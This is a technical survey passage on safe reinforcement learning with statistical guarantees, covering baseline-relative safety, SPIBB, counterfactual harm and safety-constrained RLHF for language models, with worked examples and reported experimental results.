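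A designer could then use the list of transitions to build a shield. If the list is complete, the shield prevents harm with probability 1. This gives ε = 0 with δ = 5%, which clean episodes alone could not provide. The assumption is reasonable for a board game with dice, where the rules fix the smallest probability, but hard to defend for a patient's metabolism.

If none of these assumptions is acceptable, an algorithm can still report an upper bound on the gap between its policy and an optimal one. Yang and colleagues point out that in the worst case this bound is 1, which gives no information about the policy.

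### Bayesian model checking

With a finite horizon, a user can also check a finished policy by running it. Belzner and Wirsing (2021) use a Bayesian method to do this in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*. In one of their tasks, an agent has to follow a randomly moving particle and may get too close only a set number of times. The agent must stay within this limit in at least 85% of episodes, and the user must be at least 98% confident that it does. The 85% is 1 − ε, and the 98% is a Bayesian counterpart of 1 − δ.

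The method begins with a uniform prior, which treats every possible share of clean episodes as equally likely. After s clean episodes and v violations, the updated belief is a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and v + 1. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Run an episode and record whether it broke the rule.
2. Calculate the probability, under the updated belief, that the share of clean episodes is at least 85%.
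3. Approve the policy if this probability is at least 98%, reject it if the probability is at most 2%, and otherwise run another episode.

A policy can pass after 24 clean episodes, or after 35 clean episodes and one that breaks the rule. If the user requires 100% of episodes to be clean, the algorithm rejects every policy after the first episode, because a uniform prior assigns zero probability to a share of exactly 100%.

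Belzner and Wirsing intend the 98% to limit the rate of wrong verdicts. If the prior is right, at most 2% of approved policies will be unsafe. But a particular unsafe policy can have a higher chance of passing, because it is checked again after every episode. A policy that obeys the rule in just under 85% of episodes has about a 2% chance of passing at the 24th episode, and later checks increase its total chance.

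The method can also guide learning. While confidence is below 98%, the learning algorithm tries only to reduce violations. Above that level, it gradually gives more weight to reward. On the particle task, the share of clean episodes settled slightly above 85%. A version that used the observed share instead of the confidence was more cautious than necessary and earned less reward. However, the confidence calculated during training comes from many slightly different policies, so a user has to test the final policy separately. Belzner and Wirsing note that their algorithm can still produce policies that violate the requirement.

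### Labelling trajectories instead of states

The rules so far mostly label individual states as safe or unsafe. This doesn't work for a limit on a car's average speed, because no single moment breaks it. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) therefore labels whole trajectories, or parts of them, and uses these labels to estimate which states tend to lead to violations.

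One method fits two barrier functions to a sample of trajectories, one strict and one lenient. If only the lenient function accepts a state, its safety is in doubt, so the method trains the policy more on similar situations. A neural network that compresses images of the states helps to find them. The guarantees assume that every starting state is safe and that trajectories in real use resemble those in the sample.

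Prashant and Easwaran tested this on two simulated tasks, with 1,000 trajectories and δ = 0.1%. The table shows their lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation.

| Task | After initial training | After more ordinary training | After training on doubtful states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 11% to 41% | 20% to 45% | 9% to 18% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 21% to 48% | 21% to 43% | 10% to 15% |

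The extra training more than halved the upper bounds, but a policy may still break its rule in 15% of runs, which is far too many for a rule that must never be broken. When the designer can write the rule as a formula, a shield is a stronger option. For example, adding the distance and time travelled so far to the state turns the limit on average speed into a rule about states, which a shield can enforce, just as adding the remaining budget did for total cost. Labels on trajectories are more useful for harms that people can recognise in a recording but cannot define.

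## No worse than the policy in use

Some harms occur under every available policy. No way of dosing insulin rules out hypoglycaemia entirely, so a strict rule against it would leave a doctor with nothing to prescribe. A more modest requirement is that a new policy should cause no more harm than the **baseline policy**, π_b, which is the one already in use. The constraint function is then

g(π) = expected cost of π − expected cost of π_b

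The user doesn't have to choose or defend an absolute limit, because the baseline's harm serves as the limit. The baseline has usually been running already, so it has produced data. When a learning procedure returns No Solution Found, the user can keep the baseline, which satisfies the constraint because g(π_b) = 0.

Comparing a new policy with the baseline takes more data than comparing it with a fixed limit, because the baseline's harm rate is uncertain too. Suppose the new policy harms 8% of patients. With the t bound and δ = 5%, about 500 patients are enough to show that this is below a fixed limit of 10%, if the harm rate in the sample is also 8%. If 10% is instead the baseline's harm rate, estimated from a second group, each group needs about 1,100 patients.

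The main weakness of this definition is that a policy can do as much harm as the baseline and still count as safe. If the baseline harms 10% of patients, a policy that harms 9.9% is safe by this definition, even if a doctor could easily have designed one that harms 1%. A developer who is free to choose the baseline can therefore make almost any policy look safe. Small tolerances can also add up over repeated updates. If each version may be half a percentage point worse than the last, the harm rate can rise from 10% to 20% in 20 updates. Comparing every version with the original baseline prevents this drift, and adding an absolute limit on harm rules out bad baselines.

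### From "no lower reward" to a chosen measure of harm

Early algorithms of this kind gave guarantees only about reward. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) called an algorithm safe if it has a probability of at most δ of returning a policy whose expected reward is below a chosen threshold. In the paper's experiments, that threshold was an estimate of the initial policy's reward.

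The algorithm uses a fifth of the data to choose a candidate policy and the rest to test its safety by importance sampling. To avoid candidates that look good only by luck, one version keeps the candidate close to the initial policy by mixing the initial policy into it. With a mixing weight of 0.5, for example, an action that the initial policy takes 40% of the time must be taken between 20% and 70% of the time. The algorithm chooses the weight that works best on held-out parts of the data.

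One test problem was mountain car, in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A version that used a concentration inequality could improve the policy with 900 recorded episodes, or 400 with the mixing. Versions that used the t bound or the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by repeatedly redrawing from the data, needed fewer episodes. Although δ was 5%, the algorithms wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time on this problem, and never on a small grid or on a company's advertising data.

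A user can also run the algorithm repeatedly, collecting new data with each improved policy. The 2015 paper stated that the chance of at least one bad update in k rounds is at most 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the bound to kδ, because the failure probabilities can add up across rounds.

A guarantee on reward doesn't prevent an increase in a particular harm. The insulin reward penalises both high and low glucose, so a policy could earn more reward by reducing high glucose while causing more hypoglycaemia. Thomas and colleagues' 2019 algorithm therefore lets the user supply a separate cost and compares the new policy with the current one on that cost. The guarantee on reward is the special case in which the cost is the negative of the reward.

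### The insulin experiment in detail

The insulin experiment from the first section simulated one of the ten adults in T1DMS, a metabolic simulator. The baseline was the physician's original ranges for CF and CR. The harm was the average daily penalty for low readings, which Thomas and colleagues call the prevalence of low blood glucose.

The algorithm uses the recorded days to compute a lower bound on the baseline's expected cost and an upper bound on the expected cost of each of the 27 candidates. A candidate passes if its upper bound is no higher than the baseline's lower bound. The conventional method did not include this test.

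To reduce noise in the estimates, both methods used a rough model of the patient, which was a different setting of the simulator. The best doses for this model would often have caused hypoglycaemia in the actual patient, so the methods could not rely on it to choose doses. But it could still predict which days would be unusually good or bad, and the methods used those predictions to cancel some of the random variation between days.

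Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials for each amount of data, from a few days to a year.

| | Conventional method | Method with the safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the prevalence of low glucose, under about 75 days of data | Often | Never |
| Raised it, from about 75 days | In about 5% of trials or fewer | Never |
| Returned a new policy | Always | Sometimes with one month of data, frequently from about 75 days, always from about 180 days |

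(The paper describes the 180 days as five months.) The safety test caused little delay in this case, since changes began to pass it frequently at about the point where the conventional method became reliable. With no failures in 200 independent trials, the binomial bound puts the failure probability at a given amount of data below about 1.5%. But the absence of failures depended partly on the rough model. Without it, the method with the safety test sometimes returned a policy that raised the prevalence of low glucose, though in well under 5% of trials.

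Under the baseline, the patient spent 1.02% of the time at or below 70 mg/dL, or about 15 minutes a day. None of the policies that passed the safety test increased that time, but many increased the time with high glucose, which the constraint did not cover. Thomas and colleagues then ran 32 trials with a constraint on high glucose instead. No candidate could raise the reward without increasing the time with high glucose, and the algorithm returned No Solution Found in every trial. The conventional method continued to increase the time with high glucose even with a year of data.

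They also tried a constraint on the number of minutes below 70 mg/dL. It required more data than the original cost, probably because most readings then count as 0 and provide less information.

Finally, they repeated the experiments on all ten simulated adults, with 32 trials for each. The failure rate remained well below 5% for every patient and every constraint. They kept the same starting ranges for CF and CR, which were poor choices for some of these patients. They point out that the guarantee then requires only an improvement on a poor baseline, which may itself cause frequent hypoglycaemia.

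### Copying the baseline where data are thin

Importance sampling suited the insulin policies, which made one random choice a day, but it needs far too much data when a policy makes many decisions per episode. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, avoid it by estimating a model of the environment from the data and changing the baseline only where the data are plentiful. Their method, SPIBB, works as follows:

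1. Count how often each action occurs in each state in the data.
2. If the count is below a chosen minimum, keep the baseline's probability for that action.
3. Give the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated reward.
4. Update the reward estimates for the new policy, and repeat step 3 until nothing changes.

In this invented example, the minimum count is 10. The last three columns show how often each method would choose each dose in one state.

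| Dose | Baseline | Times recorded | Estimated reward | Conventional | SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units | 10% | 8 | 0.3 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 7 units | 40% | 42 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 units | 45% | 46 | 0.6 | 0% | 85% | 95% |
| 9 units | 5% | 4 | 0.9 | 100% | 5% | 5% |

The conventional method always chooses 9 units because of four records, which may have come from four lucky days. SPIBB keeps the probability of that dose at 5%. The relaxed version can choose a rarely recorded action less often than the baseline does, but not more often, so it drops the 6-unit dose. Laroche and colleagues have no safety proof for the relaxed version, although it was usually the safer of the two in their experiments.

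For the strict version, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected reward is at most τ below the baseline's, where

τ = (4V / (1 − γ)) × √(2 × ln(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ) / minimum count) − estimated improvement

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and V is the largest possible total reward. Laroche and colleagues, who write ζ for τ, describe the bound as Bayesian, so the probability is over the environments that could have produced the data.

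This bound is far too loose to explain their results. Their first test was a grid with 25 states and 4 actions, with γ = 0.95. With a minimum count of 10 and δ = 5%, the first term of τ is about 180, although the total reward could not exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require a minimum count of about 33 million.

The experiments are more persuasive. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 data sets for each setting, trained a policy on each, and reported the average reward over the worst 1% of runs. This is a CVaR over data sets instead of episodes, so it measures how badly the learning procedure can fail. On the grid, the conventional method beat the baseline on average but sometimes learned catastrophic policies, even from large data sets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that the data contained only one or two examples of them.

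A method that penalised rarely recorded actions did well on average with a penalty weight of 0.003. At 0.002 or less it behaved like the conventional method, and at 0.004 or more it did not pursue the goal. Even at 0.003, some runs on small data sets were catastrophic. Relaxed SPIBB stayed above the baseline in the worst 1% of runs, and the strict version did slightly worse.

SPIBB is most useful when the baseline is already good. On randomly generated problems with a very good baseline, only the SPIBB methods avoided large losses in the worst 1% of runs. With a poor baseline, almost any change was an improvement, and the conventional method did better than SPIBB on small data sets. In a simulated helicopter task, a neural network version of SPIBB also improved on the baseline, while a standard deep learning method performed worse than the baseline on average.

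SPIBB requires the baseline's action probabilities, and its theory assumes that the baseline collected the data. It still did well on the grid when a random policy had collected it, although it was not completely safe with 20 or fewer recorded episodes and a low minimum count. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the sharp cut-off with a limit on how far the policy may depart from the baseline, and this limit is stricter where the estimates are less certain. The softer rule improved both safety and average reward compared with the original method at a minimum count of 10.

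### Several requirements at once

When different harms are combined into one total, a new policy can increase one harm as long as it reduces another. For example, a robot's new policy could cause more falls but fewer collisions and still pass the comparison. A user can prevent this by comparing each harm separately. Satija, Thomas and colleagues extended SPIBB to problems with safety constraints in *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021).

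In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Berducci and Grosu (2022) start from written requirements and give each safety requirement its own cost and threshold. Any violation has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, so each requirement's expected cost is a discounted probability of violating it. Their algorithm improves the policy in repeated steps, as in the 2015 work, and aims to ensure with high confidence that no step increases safety violations.

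Berducci and Grosu give the example of a cart that must carry an upright pole past a hanging obstacle to a target. The pole must not fall or hit the obstacle, and the cart must stay on its track. The pole should also stay near vertical for comfort, but it has to tilt to pass under the obstacle. They therefore rank safety above reaching the target, and the target above comfort, so that a preference for a vertical pole can't stop the cart from completing the task.

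Testing more requirements takes more data. Berducci and Grosu note that a self-driving car may have over 200 requirements. Dividing δ = 5% among 200 tests nearly triples the number of episodes that Hoeffding's inequality requires. With more tests, any change to the policy is also less likely to pass them all.

### Harm to a population and harm to a person

All these guarantees compare averages, so their meaning depends on what is averaged. A clinical trial of a bolus calculator usually shows that it works better across a population. Thomas and colleagues stress that their guarantee is for one patient's average over that patient's days. This is possible because the patient can use different settings on different days, and low glucose occurs often enough to measure. The same approach wouldn't work for a harm that can happen to a patient only once, such as a fatal reaction to a drug.

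Suppose a baseline treatment harms 10% of people and a new one harms 8%. The new treatment is safer on average, but these figures do not show whether it harms the same people:

| How the harms overlap | Harmed by both | Harmed only by the baseline | Harmed only by the new treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 8% | 2% | 0% |
| Independently | 0.8% | 9.2% | 7.2% |
| Not at all | 0% | 10% | 8% |

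Anywhere from 0% to 8% of all people could therefore be harmed if they switched treatments but not if they didn't. A randomised trial can't determine this figure, because each participant receives only one of the treatments. A trial with a million people would measure the 10% and the 8% almost exactly, but the results would fit all three rows equally well. For the same reason, Jin and Egami's conformal rule counts everyone whom a treatment might have harmed.

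Information about the participants can narrow the range. Suppose half of them are men, for whom the new treatment reduces the harm rate from 15% to 5%, and half are women, for whom it raises the rate from 5% to 11%. The overall rates are still 10% and 8%, but there must be at least 6% of the women, or 3% of all participants, whom only the new treatment harms. If a hospital gave the new treatment only to men, the overall harm rate would fall to 5%.

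### Counterfactual harm

A counterfactual definition of harm compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Richens, Beard and Thompson proposed one in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), and Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, adapted it into a constraint for reinforcement learning. Let C be the cost of an episode under the new policy, and C′ the cost that a default policy would have had under the same chance events, such as the same gusts of wind. The counterfactual harm is

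max(0, C − C′)

and the constraint requires its expected value to be 0. An episode in which the new policy does better can't compensate for one in which it does worse. If harm costs 1 in the example with two treatments, the expected difference in cost is always −0.02, while the expected counterfactual harm is anywhere from 0 to 0.08.

Vaskov and colleagues developed the constraint for vehicles that sometimes can't avoid breaking a rule. If the car from the previous section is travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from a line it must not cross, it will cross at 10 metres per second even with full braking. An ordinary constraint counts this crossing against the policy, and a multiplier method may then raise λ indefinitely. If the default is full braking and the cost is the speed at the line, a policy that brakes fully causes no counterfactual harm. One that brakes late and crosses at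 16 metres per second causes a harm of 6 metres per second.

During training, the algorithm records an episode under the policy it is learning and works out the chance events, such as how slippery the road was. It then replays a few steps with the default policy from each state the vehicle visited, under the same chance events, and estimates how the default would have done over the rest of the episode. It penalizes the policy it is learning only to the extent that this policy did worse than the default.

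Vaskov and colleagues compared this constraint with others on two simulated tasks: driving a rover around a U-shaped corridor with uncertain grip, and parking a lorry with a trailer. The default in both was a simple braking policy. They tested each learned policy from 20,000 random starting points, including many from which braking could not prevent a violation.

| Constraint during training | Rover: chance of harm | Trailer: chance of harm | Trailer: safe when braking would have been |
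|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than braking, averaged over all starting points | 6% | 23% | 80% |
| No worse than braking on average, from each state visited | 5% | 14% | 92% |
| No counterfactual harm | 5% | 11% | 94% |
| Zero probability of counterfactual harm | 2% | 17% | 93% |

In the trailer task, the ordinary relative definition (first row) produced the most harm of the ten constraints tested. The policy met its constraint but broke the safety rule in 20% of the cases where braking alone would have been safe. Vaskov and colleagues argue that replacing the average with CVaR would not solve this, because CVaR is also an average, taken over the worst cases.

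The last two constraints did better, but harm still occurred in 2% to 17% of runs, even though both require zero harm. The method aims for a low level of counterfactual harm but does not guarantee it at any confidence level.

### What a counterfactual requires

To calculate counterfactual harm, a user needs to know how likely each outcome is under each policy, and also needs a causal model that specifies the outcome of every action for every possible combination of chance events. Vaskov and colleagues point out that the transition probabilities can always be written in this form. However, many different causal models have the same transition probabilities.

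Suppose each patient has a hidden number between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely, and the baseline treatment harms those with numbers below 10. In one model the new treatment harms those below 8, and in another it harms those above 92. Both models predict harm rates of 10% for the baseline and 8% for the new treatment in any trial. But the counterfactual harm, the share of all patients whom only the new treatment would harm, is 0% in the first model and 8% in the second. Data on who received which treatment and how they fared can't show which model is right.

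Vaskov and colleagues avoid this difficulty because they wrote the simulator, so they know its equations and can replay its random numbers. An engineer with a good physical model of a lorry is in a similar position. A hospital would need to know why a drug harms some patients and not others, and often nobody knows this.

### Objections to counterfactual harm

The result also depends on the default. With a reckless driver as the default, many avoidable crashes would not count as harm. Even the braking default was imperfect, since the learned policies avoided some violations that braking did not. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) proposed comparing outcomes with a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. Vaskov and colleagues reply that a default action suits a moving system better, because a designer would otherwise have to analyse the whole system to work out what level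 of safety it can achieve. This is reasonable for vehicles, where braking is an obvious default. In medicine, the default could be the current drug, no treatment or the best treatment available elsewhere, and what counts as harm would differ for each.

A more basic objection is that requiring zero counterfactual harm forbids too much. It would rule out a vaccine that saves 1,000 lives and causes one death that would not otherwise have occurred. A limit above zero would permit the vaccine, but someone would then have to defend an absolute threshold, which comparing with a baseline was supposed to avoid.

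It is also unclear why the overlap should matter to patients who can't tell in advance which group they belong to. Each faces a 10% risk under the baseline and an 8% risk under the new treatment, so each has reason to prefer the new one, whichever row of the table is true. This objection is strong unless someone can predict who will be harmed. Then it fails, as with the men and women above, because the women have good reason to refuse the new treatment. But a separate comparison for each group already protects them, and it needs only ordinary trial data.

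## Safety constraints for language models

A developer can collect thousands of responses from a language model in an afternoon without harming anyone, so a shortage of episodes is less of a problem than in medicine. Scoring the responses is harder than collecting them, because no instrument measures how harmful a paragraph is.

The earlier definitions apply to a language model with little change. The prompt x is the state, the response y is the action, and the policy π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. Each episode has a single step. Language models write one token, or word fragment, at a time, so some algorithms treat each token as an action, but they still compute the cost only when the response is complete. The cost C(x, y) comes from a **cost model**, a second neural network that predicts which responses people consider harmful.

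### Learning a cost from comparisons

Developers often fine-tune chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to earn a high reward without moving too far from the starting model. A single comparison can mix helpfulness with harmlessness, since a refusal may be the more harmless response but the less helpful one. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two. Annotators first labelled each response as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and unsafe otherwise. They then ranked the responses to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other more often on helpfulness (69%) and safety (67%) than on a single overall preference (62%).

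The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, R, and the harmlessness rankings train the cost model. Both use the Bradley–Terry formula, which for costs is

Pr(people judge y₁ more harmful than y₂) = σ(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). If two responses have the same cost, each has a 50% chance of seeming more harmful, and a difference of 2 raises the chance for the costlier one to 88%.

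Comparisons depend only on differences in cost, so adding 10 to every cost would leave all the predictions unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore can't determine the cost that separates acceptable responses from harmful ones. Dai and colleagues used the safety labels to set this boundary at 0. Their training method treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary borderline response whose cost is 0, so the predicted chance that annotators label a response with cost C harmful is σ(C). That chance is 50% at a cost of 0, 5% at −3 and 95% at 3.

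Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0. This is difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they relaxed it to a limit on the average over prompts and responses:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ 0

A multiplier method solved this by adjusting the weight on harm during training. In a comparison with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, very high and very low weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjusted weight.

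*Safe RLHF* applied its method to the language model Alpaca-7B in three rounds. The share of responses that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53% to 2.5% on a set of evaluation prompts. Some of that drop came from new attack prompts, which the researchers collected between rounds and added to the training data. The method has no safety test, so it gives no bound on the chance that a training run ends with a model above the limit. *Safe RLHF* has nevertheless shaped much of the later work. For example, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) makes the same trade-off between reward and cost while a model generates text, without changing the model's weights.

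### Adding a safety test

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added the missing test. Their method, High-Confidence Safe RLHF, defines g(π) as the expected cost minus a limit, d, and works as follows:

1. Split the prompts into candidate data and safety data.
2. Train a candidate model on the candidate data under a deliberately pessimistic constraint: average cost + K × standard deviation of the costs ≤ d.
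3. Have the candidate answer the safety prompts, score its responses with the cost model, and compute the t bound on their average cost.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most d. Otherwise return No Solution Found, in which case the user can keep the starting model.

(As printed, the algorithm compares the bound with 0, which matches the definition of g only when d = 0.)

The pessimistic constraint makes the candidate more likely to pass the test. Its strictness depends on

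K = 4t / √B + 2t / √m

where B is the number of responses in a training batch, m is the number of safety prompts and t is the usual value from the Student t table. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. With δ = 10%, B = 100 and m = 4,000, K is about 0.56. If the costs have a standard deviation of 10, training then aims for an average cost 5.6 below the limit, although the safety test needs a margin of only 0.2. Most of the extra strictness compensates for noise in the small training batches.

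The paper proves the Seldonian guarantee, Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, using the standard argument for a test on held-out data. The proof assumes that the safety prompts are independent and come from the same distribution as the prompts in use, and that the average cost in the sample is normally distributed. The second assumption makes the algorithm quasi-Seldonian, though with 4,000 responses the approximation should be good unless a few responses have enormous costs. The paper also gives a version that uses Hoeffding's inequality, for costs with a known range.

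Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B, which have between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They compared it with Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models for both. A GPT-4 model judged responses to 100 new prompts for the two larger models:

| Model | Question | High-Confidence Safe RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
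| Llama3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

With only 100 prompts, the differences in harmlessness are close to what chance could produce. The differences in helpfulness are clearer, which is surprising because the method adds a stricter safety constraint.

The researchers tested the guarantee in 30 trials with the smallest model, a limit of 0 and δ = 10%. Each trial used 1,000 training examples redrawn from the same data. None of the 30 returned models exceeded the limit on a large held-out set. If the trials were independent, the binomial bound would put the failure probability below 9.5%, just under the 10% the theorem allows. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials didn't show whether the test would stop an unsafe one.

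Another experiment compared High-Confidence Safe RLHF with Safe RLHF by training Llama3.2-3B under limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. High-Confidence Safe RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The experiment had only one run per limit, and it can't separate the effect of the pessimistic training from that of the test.

### The theorem bounds a score

The theorem limits the average output of the cost model, C. The proof uses no facts about harm, so the theorem would hold whatever C measured. Any link between the guarantee and actual harm depends on how well the cost model predicts human judgements, and on how good those judgements are.

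In the Safe RLHF experiments, a cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds ranked 70% of test pairs as the annotators did and classified 86% of responses correctly. Those figures come from ordinary test data, but training the chatbot involves searching for responses with high rewards and low costs, which tends to find the cost model's mistakes. If the cost model scores a politely worded threat as harmless, the chatbot can lower its average cost by making its threats more polite. More safety prompts wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same cost model would score the new responses.

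High-Confidence Safe RLHF also drops the safety labels and trains its cost model only on comparisons. A limit of 0 therefore no longer corresponds to an even chance that annotators would call a response harmful. Comparisons also don't determine the costs of one prompt's responses relative to another's, since adding 10 to the cost of every response to a single prompt leaves all comparisons unchanged.

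Using the starting model's average cost on the same prompts as the limit solves part of this problem, because any constant that the cost model adds to a prompt's scores cancels when the two averages are compared. The user could then show that the new model has a lower average score than the starting model, although the starting model may be a poor standard.

People could instead label the test responses. For a 1% limit on harmful responses and δ = 5%, a model would pass the binomial test with up to 29 harmful responses out of 4,000. The guarantee would then concern human judgements rather than a network's predictions. Labelling 4,000 responses is expensive but feasible, and developers could still use the cost model for training, which needs far more scores.

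### When harmless answers pay for harmful ones

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) object to limiting only the average cost of a model's responses, even if every response is scored correctly. Suppose a model answers two prompts, and the responses have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets the limit of 0, although the second response is harmful. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation".

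The problem is worse here than for the costs in earlier sections. Those costs were never negative, so Markov's inequality could turn a limit on average cost into a limit on the probability of serious harm. The inequality does not hold for costs that can be negative. If harmless responses cost −10 and harmful ones cost 5, a model could respond harmfully to two-thirds of all prompts and still have an average cost of 0. If a developer made the harmless responses more innocuous, lowering their cost to −20, the model could respond harmfully even more often without raising the average.

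Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe according to the cost model. Further training under the average constraint did not make the model safer because it already satisfied the constraint.

An alternative constraint requires the cost C(x, y) to be at most 0 for every prompt and response. The method replaces each cost with max(0, C), so very harmless responses can't offset harmful ones in the average. The average clipped cost is 0 only if harmful responses have probability 0, which makes this an almost-sure constraint. During training, safe responses are scored only on helpfulness, while unsafe ones also incur a penalty. The penalty weight grows, up to a maximum, as long as any unsafe responses remain.

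Two starting models gave these results:

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.2 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | Constraint on every response | −13.9 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 7.5 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 77% | 46% |
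| Llama3.2-3B | Constraint on every response | −12.4 | 91% | 69% |

The Safe RLHF version of Llama had an average cost far below 0, but 23% of its responses were still unsafe. Clipping the costs substantially reduced that share, and in these experiments it did not make the models less helpful than they were at the start.

However, none of the models satisfied the constraint. A language model normally gives every possible sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, so it will almost certainly break a rule that covers every response. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that finding a model that never breaks such a rule may be impossible, and they aim for safety on nearly all prompts, without a statistical guarantee. The last two columns differ partly because GPT-4 judged a different set of prompts, but one would also expect a gap of more than 20 percentage points if training had exploited errors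 in the cost model.

Clipping would also be useful in a safety test. Clipped costs are never negative, so Markov's inequality applies again. If a test showed that the average clipped cost was at most 0.05, no more than 5% of responses could have a cost of 1 or more. High-Confidence Safe RLHF could use clipped costs without a new proof, because its theorem covers any score that meets the same statistical assumptions.

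### Constraining the worst responses

A less strict reply to the objection is to limit the tail of the cost distribution. The algorithm in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) samples responses from the new model and a reference model, sorts each set by cost, and compares the two lists rank by rank. If the new model's cost is no higher at any rank, its costs have **stochastic dominance** over the reference model's in the safe direction, meaning that costs above any given level are no more likely than under the reference model.

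The training constraint is weaker than this definition. It requires the average improvement across ranks to be at least 10, but counts any rank where the new model is worse as zero. Suppose costs fall by 20 at 99% of ranks and rise by 100 at the worst 1%. The average improvement is then 19.8, so the model meets the constraint even though its worst responses have become much more harmful, which is another case of the compensation problem. The paper proves that the constraint reduces risk if no rank gets worse, and reports that this condition typically nearly holds by the end of training.

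Users can also give some ranks more weight. If they count only the highest-cost responses, they are comparing CVaR, the average cost of the worst fraction of responses, and improvements in ordinary responses no longer help. In experiments with Qwen2.5-3B, the cost model rated 97% of the CVaR version's responses as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the reference model. The CVaR version's worst responses were better than Safe RLHF's, but its average cost was higher and it was less helpful.

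Two other versions did not improve on Safe RLHF. The version with equal weights produced 92% safe responses, and one that concentrated on a single quantile produced 88%, with large differences between training runs. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, a GPT-4 model rated the CVaR version above Safe RLHF in 29% of comparisons and below it in 25%. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

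As with the constraint on every response, there was no held-out test, so there is no confidence level. A tail measure also depends on how the cost model compares different prompts, which the human rankings don't determine. If the cost model adds 10 to all costs for medical questions, harmless medical answers can rank among the "worst" responses. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a different approach that maximises the average reward of the worst fraction of responses. This makes CVaR the training objective but sets no limit on it.

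### Conformal limits on answers and actions

A developer who can't retrain a model can still control when it answers. Conformal risk control limits the expected loss on the next case and needs only an adjustable setting and a set of scored examples. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) applies it to measures such as the rate of safety violations and treats the language models as black boxes.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) studies a system that gives an answer only if a reliability score is above a cut-off. The goal is that, with confidence 1 − δ, the average error among the answers it gives is at most α. The procedure tests cut-offs from the strictest to the most lenient, and a cut-off passes if

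observed error + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration answers above the cut-off. It stops at the first failure and uses the last cut-off that passed. This order removes the need to divide δ among the tests. The procedure can approve an unsafe cut-off only if the first unsafe one it reaches passes, and the chance of that is at most δ.

Suppose α is 10% and δ is 5%. With 1,000 answers above the cut-off, the observed error rate can be at most 5.7%. With fewer than 185, the cut-off fails even if every answer is correct, so the search has to begin at a cut-off that leaves at least that many. The limit also applies only to the answers the system gives, so a system can meet it while refusing 99% of questions and being almost useless.

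The tasks in that paper include question answering and extracting data from text, where a mistake counts as the loss. Prinster and colleagues tested their method on medical questions, where the loss was the share of false claims in an answer. Being more cautious doesn't always reduce this loss. If one of four claims is false and the system removes a true one, the false share rises from 25% to 33%. Their version of conformal risk control allows for losses that can rise with caution, and it kept the false share closer to the target than existing methods did while retaining more true claims.

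The same paper explains how to sample from a policy that lies between a safe language model and an optimised one. The system draws a response from one of the models and accepts it with a probability that depends on how likely each model was to produce it. If it rejects the response, it draws again. Neither model needs retraining, because both can already calculate those probabilities. Stricter limits can require more draws and therefore more computing time.

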